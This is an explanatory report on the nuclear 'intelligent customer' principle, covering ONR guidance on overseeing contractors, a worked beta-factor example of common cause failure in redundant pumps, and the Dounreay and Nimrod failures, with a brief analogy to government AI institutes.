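# Regulator Technical Competence and the Intelligent Customer: From Nuclear Safety to AI Institutes

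## What an intelligent customer is and why nuclear safety requires one

An intelligent customer is an organisation that can specify the work it needs, supervise that work, and judge whether the result is acceptable. The term has its strictest meaning in nuclear safety, where it describes a remedy for a common problem, which is that the people who must accept a safety claim often know less about the subject than the people making it. For example, a power company that buys a reactor did not design it. The engineers who calculated how its pipes would behave in an earthquake may work for another firm in another country, and may have retired by the time anyone asks about their assumptions. Someone at the power company still has to accept their work, and the company then relies on it for decades while running the plant.

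### Licensee, contractor and regulator

In Great Britain nobody may install or operate a power reactor without a nuclear site licence, which goes to a company for a defined site and specified activities. That company, the licensee, is legally responsible for safety at the site. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), grants the licences, attaches conditions to them and inspects the sites. There were 36 licensed sites when ONR published *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021). Contractors are the outside firms and individuals who supply the licensee with goods or services under a commercial contract. They range from the reactor's designer to the people who weld its pipes or write its safety analyses.

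Much of what these parties exchange concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A nuclear safety case has to show that a plant can run within safe limits and conditions, and that the licensee has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR explains that this usually means following established good practice. Where none exists, the licensee has to keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Because no rule fixes that point in advance, the licensee needs people who understand the plant well enough to decide where it lies and defend the decision.

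A licensee may hire contractors for much of this work, including writing the safety case, but it cannot transfer the responsibility to them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty in the field, does not specifically mention contractors, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011) treats it as a clear implication that a licensee with prime responsibility for safety answers for its contractors and for subcontractors at every level. A licensee that cannot tell good work from bad has this responsibility in law but cannot fulfil it in practice. ONR lists decisions about contractors among the direct contributors to problems at two reactor construction projects, Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

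### The British and international definitions

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the framework its inspectors use to judge safety cases, define the intelligent customer as a capability of an organisation. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors that adds seven principles on the use of contractors, repeats the definition. An organisation with this capability can:

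- understand where and when work is needed;
- specify what the work should be;
- understand and set suitable standards for it;
- supervise and control it;
- review and evaluate the result, and accept it (or not).

The first item is easy to overlook. A company that does not know its own plant will not notice that an old analysis no longer matches the equipment, so it will never order a new one. No contractor can be at fault for this omission, because the company has not hired one to do the work.

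The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries adopt, prefers the term "informed customer". Its glossary defines this as the capability to have clear knowledge and understanding of the product or service supplied. GSR Part 2, the agency's requirements on leadership and management, goes further by requiring the organisation itself to keep the competence to specify the scope and standard of what it buys, and then to assess whether the product or service meets the safety requirements.

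The IAEA requirement covers the start and end of a purchase. The British definition adds recognising that work is needed and supervising it while it is under way. Supervision matters because some faults are visible only for a while. An engineer can check the steel reinforcement in a wall before the concrete is poured, but afterwards must take someone else's word for it or drill into the wall.

The gap between the two should not be overstated, partly because the citations are inconsistent. ONR also credits a definition of "intelligent customer" to the IAEA, and the wording is close to GSR Part 2, but its reference leads to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's booklet. Human Factors 101's *The “Intelligent Customer”*, an explainer on a specialist website, attributes another wording to the IAEA. That version does include supervision, along with technical review before, during and after the work.

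It also describes the intelligent customer as an attribute of an organisation rather than of individual post holders, and ONR agrees. The sentence ONR credits to the IAEA allows for "an organisation (or individual)", but ONR's own position is that the function belongs to the licensee as a whole. A number of trained people perform it, and the licensee's board is the ultimate intelligent customer. One expert engineer is not enough, because the company would lose its judgement if that engineer resigned.

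Human Factors 101 suggests that such an organisation should know enough to do the work itself if the contractor disappeared. ONR's standard, which is the one inspectors apply, is less demanding. When contractors prepare a safety case, the licensee must understand the limits of their analysis, challenge it, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but it need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself. The difference is large in practice, because keeping a few people who can find the weak point in a calculation costs far less than keeping a whole department that could produce it.

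### Where the function sits inside a licensee

Every licensee keeps a nuclear baseline, which documents the posts, people and skills it needs to manage nuclear safety. The baseline includes the core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and people that the licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. The intelligent customer function is part of this capability.

Staff "within its own organisation" need not all be direct employees, although ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement. ONR accepts staff on secondment from a parent company, provided that they cannot go back and leave a gap. It also accepts "embedded contractors", who go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks and need no more supervision than an ordinary employee. They can even act as the intelligent customer. ONR cares about continuity and control, and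 a person's formal employer is weak evidence of either. However, ONR treats the firm that designed the reactor as an outside resource and never as part of the core safety capability, no matter how long the firm stays involved.

Licensees therefore need somebody of their own who understands the design. The design authority is the function within a licensee that is responsible for the integrity of the plant's design, and has the knowledge to maintain it, for as long as the plant exists. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) sets out what that involves. The design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant, with a line of its own to the board. It approves or rejects design changes, and can recommend that operations stop. It should know why the design is the way it is, down to being able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, though ONR concedes that this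 will normally depend on a close contract with a "responsible designer", an outside firm that keeps the detailed knowledge. (It need not own the safety case, which ordinarily belongs to the operations side once a plant is running.)

Where the design authority relies on a responsible designer in this way, it must be an intelligent customer for that firm's work. ONR draws the arrangement as nested circles, with the licensee on the outside, then the core capability, the design authority, and the design authority's intelligent customer role. The diagram covers design, but licensees buy many other things, and ONR also expects intelligent customer roles in maintenance, procurement, IT, training and decommissioning. The intelligent customer function therefore sits partly within the design authority and partly elsewhere in the core safety capability.

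The phrase "controlling mind" concerns authority more than knowledge. A licensee is the controlling mind if it alone makes the decisions about its licensed activities. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency holds that giving up this control would contradict the licensee's primary responsibility for safety, and ONR adds that parent companies should not interfere unduly. A licensee could have excellent engineers and still not be the controlling mind, if its owners routinely overruled them. Equally, its board could be free to decide but have nobody to warn it that a contractor's analysis was wrong. ONR distinguishes "controlling mind" from the similar legal term "directing mind", which it lists separately and which refers to the managers whose state of mind is treated as the company's own.

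A suitably qualified and experienced person, or SQEP, is someone shown to have the training and experience that a safety-related task requires. Under the standard licence conditions, only SQEPs may do work that could affect safety, and SQEPs whom the licensee has formally appointed must control and supervise operations. The rule also covers contractors' staff, including those who work off site, "wherever in the world they happen to be", as ONR puts it. A welder in a foreign factory may therefore need to be a SQEP even if they have no part in the intelligent customer function. The licensee also needs SQEPs of its own, and ONR asks in an inspection guide for enough of them to do the in-house work and to manage and supervise the contractors on site. The cost of these staff is easy to leave out of a plan to save money by outsourcing.

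### Buyers and regulators

In nuclear guidance, the term "intelligent customer" refers to the licensee, because the licensee is the buyer. People who borrow the term for other industries may be tempted to apply it to the regulator as well, but a regulator does not order or pay for the safety case it reads. In fact, ONR recovers the cost of its assessment from the company that applies for a licence. A regulator can refuse permission, but it cannot reject the work for breach of contract.

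According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the regulator should verify that the licensee has the in-house competence to judge safety-related work, whoever does the work. The regulator does this by examining a sample of activities, and it should not duplicate the licensee's oversight of contractors. It may thus approve a plant without having checked most of the calculations behind it. That is reasonable only if the regulator has enough technical knowledge of its own to tell whether the licensee checked them properly.

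Regulators have a parallel duty under GSR Part 1, the IAEA's requirements for governments and regulators, to employ enough qualified and competent staff for the facilities they oversee. A 2018 IAEA guide, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, recommends ways to comply. The IAEA writes its requirements with "shall" and its guides with "should". A country that follows the standards must meet the requirements but may replace the measures in a guide with equivalent ones. Neither requirements nor guides bind a state automatically, except in operations that the IAEA assists, and most of their force comes from countries choosing to adopt them.

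A regulator also needs to be an intelligent customer when it buys advice. ONR may seek independent data and advice from outside when it assesses an applicant, and some regulators rely on a technical support organisation, a body that supplies them with scientific and technical expertise. The regulator has to ask the right question, check that the adviser has no stake in the answer, and judge whether the answer is any good. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tells regulators to make sure they know of any conflicts of interest among such advisers. It also says that an inspection agency that a licensee hires to check contractors is itself a contractor, so the licensee has to oversee it too. The same logic applies to regulators, which benefit from a second opinion only if they can weigh it against the first.

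A public body can also be a buyer without being the licensee or the regulator. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) describes itself as an "intelligent client" on sites where a separate company holds the licence and is the competent, regulated organisation. ONR warns that "intelligent client", as British infrastructure bodies use it, is about running projects and programmes and does not mean the same as "intelligent customer".

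### Where the term came from

Before privatisation, most of Britain's nuclear operators were state bodies with large in-house technical staffs. In 1996 the advanced gas-cooled reactors and the country's one pressurised water reactor passed to a private company, British Energy, whose two subsidiaries held the licences. The subsidiaries had already cut staff in the run-up to the sale. Shortly afterwards, each began a systematic programme of further cuts, called "Vision 2000" and "Route 21".

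In 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's forerunner, audited both licensees to find out whether they could still do their job. The report is available partly because the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, filed it with the US regulator in a dispute over a plant takeover proposed by a company half-owned by British Energy. The inspectors found that one licensee had been cutting posts without a formal process for identifying the minimum skills it had to keep. In several key areas, only one person had the necessary expertise. Contractors were filling the gaps, some of them staff the company had recently let go, and supervising them added to the remaining staff's workload. The other licensee kept a register of posts that needed SQEPs, but it relied on outsiders to fill some of them, so in some areas it could not take safety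 decisions using its own people's expertise.

The inspectors did not think the power stations were in immediate danger, but they required the staff cuts to stop and told both companies to write policies on why, when and how to use contractors, "including their 'intelligent customer' requirements". Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*, a trade-press article, lists the same demand among the actions that followed in January 2000. British Energy wanted one central technical team to serve both licensees, but the inspectorate withheld its agreement in the areas that mattered for safety, partly because it expected each licensee to have its own intelligent customer capability.

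The concept is older than ONR, which Human Factors 101 credits with developing it. ONR became a statutory body only under the Energy Act 2013, but its forerunner had already devoted an appendix to the "Intelligent Customer Function" in the 1999 report, a year after an audit of the Dounreay research site raised related concerns. It is unclear whether the inspectors coined the phrase or took it from government purchasing. By 2011 it had spread well beyond Britain, and experts from nine countries produced the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's booklet, which offered "smart buyer" as an alternative.

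Governments now run institutes to test and study advanced AI systems. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. The companies that build these systems know them far better than any outsider. For officials to rely on an institute's conclusions about a company's safety claims, the institute needs enough competence of its own to recognize when those claims are inadequate.

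## How a buyer judges safety work it did not do itself

A licensee buying a safety analysis describes the job, picks a firm to do it, and decides whether to accept the result. A licensee that does not understand the subject can make a mistake at any of these steps without noticing. ONR's guide for inspectors, NS-TAST-GD-049 (issue 7.2, July 2024), describes what a competent buyer does.

The guide sets out seven principles. A licensee should (1) keep a core safety capability; (2) stay accountable for, and in control of, everything others do on its behalf; (3) decide what to buy and what to do in-house under a policy that takes nuclear safety into account; (4) maintain an intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that could affect nuclear safety; (5) give such work only to competent firms with adequate resources; (6) make sure contractors' staff understand why the work matters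 for safety; and (7) check that the work meets the required standard.

### From the need to the accepted result

In a hypothetical case, a licensee has two pumps, either of which can cool its reactor after a fault, and needs to know how often both would fail when called on.

The licensee first needs to notice that the old analysis no longer fits, perhaps because the plant has changed its maintenance schedule, and to know which part of the safety case relies on it. It then decides whether to do the new analysis itself. ONR accepts that cost may influence this choice, as long as it does not override safety. Inspectors may ask harder questions if a licensee wants to contract out the management of an activity, because the licensee might then lose control of that activity.

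The licensee next writes the specification, which defines the question the contractor must answer. If the licensee asks only how often each pump fails, the contractor can do flawless work without finding out how often the pumps fail together, which is what the licensee needs to know. ONR's *LC 26* (2025), an inspection guide on the control and supervision of operations, expects the licensee to have enough expertise of its own to define all work specifications, including the standards that apply. For the pumps, those standards might cover which failure records are relevant and how to treat faults that could disable both.

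When the licensee then chooses a contractor, its tender documents should state the competence, resources and safety culture it expects, and it should check each bidder's capacity, quality certification and safety record. ONR wants contractors to do only the work that the licensee has assessed them as competent to do, so a good general reputation is not enough. Contractors' staff should be as well qualified for the task as the licensee's own staff would have to be. The same applies to subcontractors, and licensees should avoid unnecessarily long chains of them.

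How closely the licensee supervises the work depends on the risk and the contractor's track record. It can supervise less if the contractor's own checks prove reliable. ONR describes control as largely procedural and supervision as largely behavioural. In the pump example, control would mean making sure the analyst works from approved, up-to-date drawings. Supervision would mean an engineer talking to the analyst halfway through and discovering that they have wrongly assumed the pumps have separate power supplies.

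When the analysis arrives, the licensee reviews it and has to be able to tell whether the contractor followed a suitable method and used the correct data and assumptions. The licensee also confirms that the work is complete and meets the specification, and an intelligent customer formally accepts it. The licensee may bring in outside experts to help. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) adds to the usual definition of the intelligent customer that the organisation must "own the outputs". Once the licensee has accepted the analysis, it is responsible for any mistakes in it.

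Finally, the licensee should be able to take the lead in presenting the safety argument to the regulator. If only the contractor can answer the inspector's questions, the licensee does not understand its own safety case.

Inspectors cannot follow every contract, so they select some activities and ask for eight demonstrations:

| | Step | What the licensee has to explain or show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise the need | How it judges when it needs outside expertise |
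| 2 | Recognise the need | That it understands how the work bears on the safety case |
| 3 | Specify and set standards | How it arrived at the specification |
| 4 | Choose the contractor | How it assessed the technical quality of the bids |
| 5 | Choose the contractor | Why the chosen firm suited this particular task |
| 6 | Supervise | How it monitored the work's possible effect on nuclear safety, and judged whether this was adequate |
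| 7 | Review and accept | How it evaluated the result and decided that the quality was good enough |
| 8 | Present | That it can lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator |

### How much the customer has to know

Under ONR's rule on depth, a licensee must be able to challenge an analysis but need not be able to perform it. The licensee decides how much knowledge and how many people this requires for each function.

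Suppose, using illustrative figures, that each of the two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. The contractor multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 and reports that both will fail together once in a million demands.

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Their failures are not independent if a technician fits the wrong seal to both, if one flood reaches both, or if both contain the same design error. ONR calls this common cause failure, meaning that a single event or cause makes two or more items fail. Engineers usually allow for it with the beta-factor model, which is still the default in engineering standards according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The model divides each pump's failures into those that affect that pump alone and those that disable the whole group. Beta (β) is the fraction that disable the whole group.

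If p is the chance that a given pump fails on demand, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the contractor claimed.

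| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both pumps fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 2% | 48,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 20% | 5,000 demands |

A β of 10% is not pessimistic. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed equipment with built-in spares, and higher values where components share an environment, design or maintenance. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), a study of nuclear plant risk, used 2% to 20% for common cause failures within a system. The contractor's figure is right only if β is zero, because it leaves out shared causes.

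Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. By the contractor's method, the failure rate would fall to one in a billion, but with a β of 10% it would stay at about one in 10,000, because a shared cause disables all three. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft revision of the framework that inspectors use, states that the possibility of common cause failure limits reliability, however many duplicates there are.

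The customer can expose the mistake by asking what the two pumps have in common. An engineer needs to know that multiplying failure probabilities assumes the pumps fail independently, which is elementary. They also need to know the plant well enough to press the point, for example whether the pumps come from the same manufacturer, stand in the same room, or are maintained by the same crew on the same day. The licensee probably knows these things better than the contractor. The engineer does not need to collect failure records, model the cooling system or fit any statistics.

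It also helps to know what a believable answer looks like. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) advises that claims about common cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, which it considers the best that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An engineer who remembers this can reject one in a million on sight. (For these pumps, one shared failure in 100,000 demands corresponds to a β of 1%, the bottom of the typical range.)

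The question also concerns the part of the analysis with the least evidence. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total, but very little about failures with a common cause. A contractor may have excellent data for the figure of one in 1,000 and almost none to support the assumption that the failures are independent.

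The customer could challenge this analysis without redoing it because the contractor had left something out, which is an easy mistake to spot. That is harder when the contractor has an answer. Suppose the firm replies that the pumps come from different manufacturers and stand in separate rooms, so β is only 0.1% and both pumps would fail about once in 500,000 demands. It cites *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, which does use values as low as 0.02%. But those values are for common cause failures at the level of the whole plant, and the range for failures within one system starts at 2%. A customer who has only learned to ask about shared causes might well accept the reply.

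The pumps' own record could not show whether a β of 0.1% is correct, because at that value a shared failure would occur only once in a million demands. The limit of one in 100,000 does not automatically rule out the claim, since ONR accepts that good data and better analysis could justify a lower figure in exceptional circumstances. To judge whether this is such a case, the licensee would need somebody who could do the analysis, or come close.

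The licensee can also refuse to rely on the argument. Where common cause failure prevents a system from being reliable enough, the 2014 principles call for at least two independent safety measures that work differently and are physically separate. A customer that cannot evaluate a sophisticated claim can therefore insist on more equipment, which is expensive but safe, and takes less expertise than a dispute about β. The depth rule works much better for a customer that is free to reject the argument than for one that has to decide whether the contractor is right.

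The licensee has to judge how much knowledge it needs, and a company that knows little about common cause failure may not realise that it needs an expert in it. The rule on depth also does not cover how new engineers will get experience. Engineers learn where analyses go wrong partly by doing them, so a licensee that buys every analysis for twenty years may slowly run out of people who can challenge one.

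The draft 2026 principles extend the duty of oversight to AI. A licensee that has used AI to generate part of a safety case should assure itself that the material is appropriate for its purpose, and ONR wants it to tell readers when AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. An AI system could leave out common cause failure just as a contractor could, and the licensee would need the same knowledge to notice the omission.

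### Keeping the people who can ask

A licensee may have only one or two people who would have questioned the pump analysis. Its nuclear baseline is meant to show whether it has enough of them. The baseline covers every role that could affect nuclear safety, at all levels. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the British industry's own guide, compares the baseline to a safety case for the organisation. The baseline should describe a fully capable organisation, not just the minimum staff needed to shut the plant down safely.

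ONR says the people named in such a document must realistically be able to do the work. Showing that all roles are "covered" is not sufficient, because it is easy to fill in names. One engineer might be the intelligent customer for pumps, valves and electrical supplies but have time for only one of them. Licensees should allow for leave, training and sickness when they work out staff numbers, and formally assess the risk if someone is away for more than four weeks. Nobody should both carry out an activity and oversee it.

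When ONR assesses these numbers, it puts more weight on indicators such as backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work than on a detailed study of every task. It does not expect licensees to produce such a study, because that would not be practicable. The Forum suggests other indicators, including the number of people new to their role and the amount of work staff have to redo. All of these can show that the people who should be challenging analyses are overloaded, but they do not measure whether anyone is able to do so.

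The next safeguard is vulnerability analysis, in which the licensee looks for where it could lose a capability. The most obvious vulnerability is a singleton, a person or supplier who is the only available source of an essential skill. Others include impending retirements, people with conflicting roles, and roles that contractors hold. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a fictional department in which every post is full, so a headcount would find nothing wrong. Yet three of its eight types of post need immediate action, because the safety manager and the senior engineers are about to retire and another engineer is a singleton with no successor.

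The usual remedies are to recruit or train a second person, make roles interchangeable, and draw up a succession plan. Some skills take so long to acquire that a licensee may choose to train more people than it currently needs. Contractors can be singletons too, and if a licensee depends on one specialised firm for essential safety work, ONR expects the licensee to justify the decision and explain what it would do if the contract ended. The answer depends partly on how much the work requires knowledge of the particular site, which a replacement firm would have to learn from scratch.

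There should also be a formal handover whenever an intelligent customer role changes hands or a project moves into a new phase, so that successors know what their predecessors knew. Suppose an engineer accepted the pump analysis on condition that different crews would maintain the two pumps. If the next engineer never hears about this condition, a manager could combine the crews to save money and invalidate the analysis without anyone noticing.

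The licensee can also compare changes against the baseline. One of British Energy's licensees had no such baseline when it cut posts in the 1990s. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also warns about "salami slicing", in which a company divides a large reorganisation into small steps that each look harmless. A licensee that compares each step only with the previous one will miss their combined effect.

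With limited staff, the licensee has to decide which work to check most closely. ONR permits a graded approach, in which oversight depends on how much the work matters for nuclear safety and what surveillance has already been done. This is sensible, but someone has to grade the work before it starts. If they classify the pump analysis as a routine update, the engineer who would have asked about shared causes may never see it.

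Embedded contractors and staff seconded from a parent company can fill some of the gaps. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum would include an embedded contractor in the baseline if the plant continuously needs their role for safe operation. It would leave out a crane maintenance firm, or a safety case author who comes in for a busy period, but the licensee must still act as intelligent customer for their work. The baseline should show which roles contractors hold, and the licensee should include those roles in its succession plans and vulnerability analysis. ONR does not generally require a baseline review when one qualified employee replaces another, but it does if the replacement is a contractor.

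Secondees may all leave at once, for instance if the parent company needs them to rescue another project. ONR's condition that secondees must not leave a gap therefore applies to the whole group as well as to each person. The Forum also recommends a written agreement on how long each secondment will last and who manages the secondee.

Neither guide sets a maximum share of contractors and secondees. ONR asks the licensee to justify the balance, and to keep enough direct employees to govern nuclear safety without any loss of capability. Contractors may also have divided loyalties. The reasoning behind the rule against overseeing one's own work would also apply to an embedded contractor accepting an analysis by the firm that employs them.

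### Paperwork and understanding

A licensee can write an intelligent customer policy, train and appoint the post holders, list them on the baseline, analyse its vulnerabilities every quarter and audit the whole arrangement, and still employ nobody who would ask what the two pumps have in common. All this also produces a lot of paperwork, which may make matters worse if updating the baseline takes up the time of the engineer who would have asked.

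Critics of British nuclear regulation have made a broader version of this complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* lists three fundamental regulatory causes of high cost and delay, one of which is putting process before outcome, with complex procedures serving as protection. The government's announcement of the review, *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*, blames overly complex and misunderstood regulation. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also sees a danger within the industry, where companies that add compliance afterwards encourage a culture "aimed at the appearance rather than spirit of compliance".

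The regulator has conceded part of the point. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that a single guide on safety cases would replace two earlier ones. The aim is to help licensees make their safety cases practical again, so that staff use them to run the plant safely and licensees no longer write them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

The intelligent customer guide answers the objection by telling ONR inspectors to look at what the licensee does. They should look for evidence that the licensee uses its contractor policy and has questioned and challenged contractors' work. Where a contractor has done poor work, they should ask whether the licensee identified the problem. Most of the eight demonstrations require the licensee to explain its decisions about a real job, which is hard to do from a policy document. The supervision guide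 treats how a licensee applies its arrangements as a greater test than how comprehensive its documentation is, so ONR sends inspectors to the workplace to talk to managers and the people doing the work.

This reply is partly right. An analysis that the licensee sent back with technical reasons would be better evidence of competence than any policy. But the method relies on the inspector's knowledge. A well-prepared manager can fluently explain how the company reviewed the pump analysis, and only an inspector who knows about common cause failure will notice that the explanation leaves it out.

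The draft 2026 principles would rely on that knowledge even more. Their section on common cause failure drops the limit of one in 100,000 demands without giving another figure. This prevents anyone from satisfying the principle merely by quoting the number, but it also removes a quick way for less experienced engineers and inspectors to spot an implausible claim. The draft also shortens the definition of the intelligent customer, keeping the ability to understand when work is needed and to specify it, but moving oversight and acceptance to a separate list of supply chain arrangements. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave 18 September 2026 as the end of the consultation and December as the expected date of the final version.

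## Failures traced to missing in-house expertise

Inspectors and public inquiries have investigated several organisations that accepted safety work without being able to judge it, or without trying to. Some never specified what they needed, some did not supervise the work, and some did not understand the result. In other cases, someone inside the organisation saw the danger but the decision-makers did not listen. The difference matters because hiring another engineer does little for an organisation that ignores the ones it has.

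### Dounreay: a licensee dependent on its contractors

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) had developed fast reactors and reprocessed their fuel at the Dounreay research site on the north coast of Scotland. As the licensee, UKAEA had to judge the hazards of ageing plants and old waste, and the work of its contractors. In May 1998 a contractor's digger cut through a power cable, leaving the part of the site that handled nuclear fuel without power for 16 hours.

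The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, then audited the whole site with Scotland's environmental regulator. A minister gave Parliament the audit's terms of reference (Hansard, 1998). They began with "the effects of contractorisation", so the authorities already suspected that the problems went beyond the digger incident.

The auditors reported in September that organisational changes had weakened the site by bringing in more contract staff, losing experienced workers and blurring responsibilities for safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reports that they also found UKAEA depended too heavily on contractors and had no comprehensive strategy for its radioactive waste. They suspected that it had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks".

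A licensee in this position cannot order work on a hazard that it does not know about, so it fails before it writes its first specification. The severed cable is less clearly linked to missing expertise, because poor supervision of the digging or an out-of-date drawing could explain it, and neither would prove that UKAEA lacked nuclear expertise. The accident prompted the regulators to investigate, but most of what they found had little to do with the cable.

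UKAEA accepted that it needed a "culture change". It also pointed out that the auditors had judged the site to be under proper control and "presently safe".

The audit produced 143 recommendations. UKAEA had carried out 89 of them by 2001, and the regulators told Nuclear Engineering International that UKAEA's most important response had been a plan for restoring the site. Many of the other 54 concerned decommissioning and waste, work that will take decades. The Health and Safety Executive's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* covers the remaining work up to April 2008, when a new company, Dounreay Site Restoration Limited, took over the licence.

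The site was slower to rebuild its expertise than its paperwork. Laurence Williams, the chief nuclear inspector, praised its progress over the first three years but told BBC News that full decommissioning would depend critically on recruiting enough qualified staff.

### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody read

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

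The designers had introduced the flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to find them between 2001 and 2005, when it obtained a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, did the first two phases of the work. The ministry's own Nimrod project team, which managed the fleet, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. On paper the arrangement was sound, because it provided an expert supplier, a customer to check the supplier's work and a second opinion.

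Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ had all failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot duct, hazard H73, was both. At the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was left. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave judged that the project team failed to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage.

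The team had delegated management of the task to a relatively junior person. According to a BBC report preserved by News Sniffer, the inquiry considered this person, a civilian official, too inexperienced and not competent for the task. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case existed, although the people there flew and repaired the aircraft every day.

Much of this has little to do with engineering knowledge. Anyone who looked at the reports could have seen that many hazards were still open, and a customer with no aeronautical training could have asked why. Haddon-Cave attributes the neglect to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone assumes the aircraft is safe, writing the safety case becomes a clerical task, and it seems reasonable to give it to somebody junior.

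The next step did require expertise, because after the handover the project team had to decide for itself how serious the outstanding hazards were. It rated the hot duct "tolerable". To see that this was wrong, the assessor had to work out that fuel could get into the same compartment as the duct, that the duct was hot enough to ignite it, and that nobody could put out the fire.

In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced". According to his own Review, the contractor left the fatal hazard unassessed, and the ministry's staff assessed it incorrectly. This complicates the case for simply bringing such work in-house.

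### How the ministry lost its engineers

The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the ministry came to have so few people who could do better. In the 1990s a Chief Engineer of the RAF was accountable for the airworthiness of every fleet. He chaired regular reviews at which the officers in charge of each aircraft type had to justify its safety under cross-examination. One former official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" if you did not know what was happening to your fleet. If a non-engineer filled a management post, the rules also required qualified engineers in the posts directly above and below.

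The ministry abolished the Chief Engineer's post in 2000, and the reviews ended with it. Audits continued, but they tended to check whether teams were following procedures. Few of the officers who directly supervised the leaders of aircraft project teams had engineering backgrounds. From 2002 these supervisors were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, until an engineer took over in 2005.

Some officials defended the trend. They argued that industry was doing more of the support work, so fewer posts needed an engineering qualification, and that the modernised armed forces needed people with business skills. This gets the idea of an intelligent customer backwards. A ministry that outsources aircraft repairs can manage with fewer engineers, but they need to be good ones, because they have to find mistakes by questioning a supplier instead of discovering them while doing the work.

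The project teams also lost the means to study their own aircraft. The RAF once had staff who searched maintenance records for trends, such as a rising number of fuel leaks. Successive cuts removed most of this capacity, and a reorganisation in 2004 merged the remaining technical support for aircraft with that for ships and land equipment. The teams could not do the analysis themselves and had no money to buy it, even if they could have found a firm that knew enough. They could no longer recognise that work was needed, which is the first ability listed in the British definition of an intelligent customer.

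In 1998 a review team reported that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience, and warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". When Haddon-Cave visited the base ten years later, the lower ranks told him much the same.

The organisation responsible for supporting the aircraft was meanwhile trying to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Its 2003 business plan listed 12 top-level risks, none of which concerned safety or airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod team had to make these savings while supporting aircraft in two wars and keeping the fleet flying past its planned retirement.

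The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. The biggest change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which opened in April 2010 under a senior officer and was separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, which covers the authority's first two years, new rules required engineers in airworthiness posts above a certain rank to be chartered, or certified by a professional body. The authority's auditors also checked whether project teams had enough suitably qualified staff.

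Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the safety cases. The ministry did not go that far. The operating commands manage the cases and the authority audits them, which is closer to the nuclear model, in which the regulator examines the case but the licensee has to understand it.

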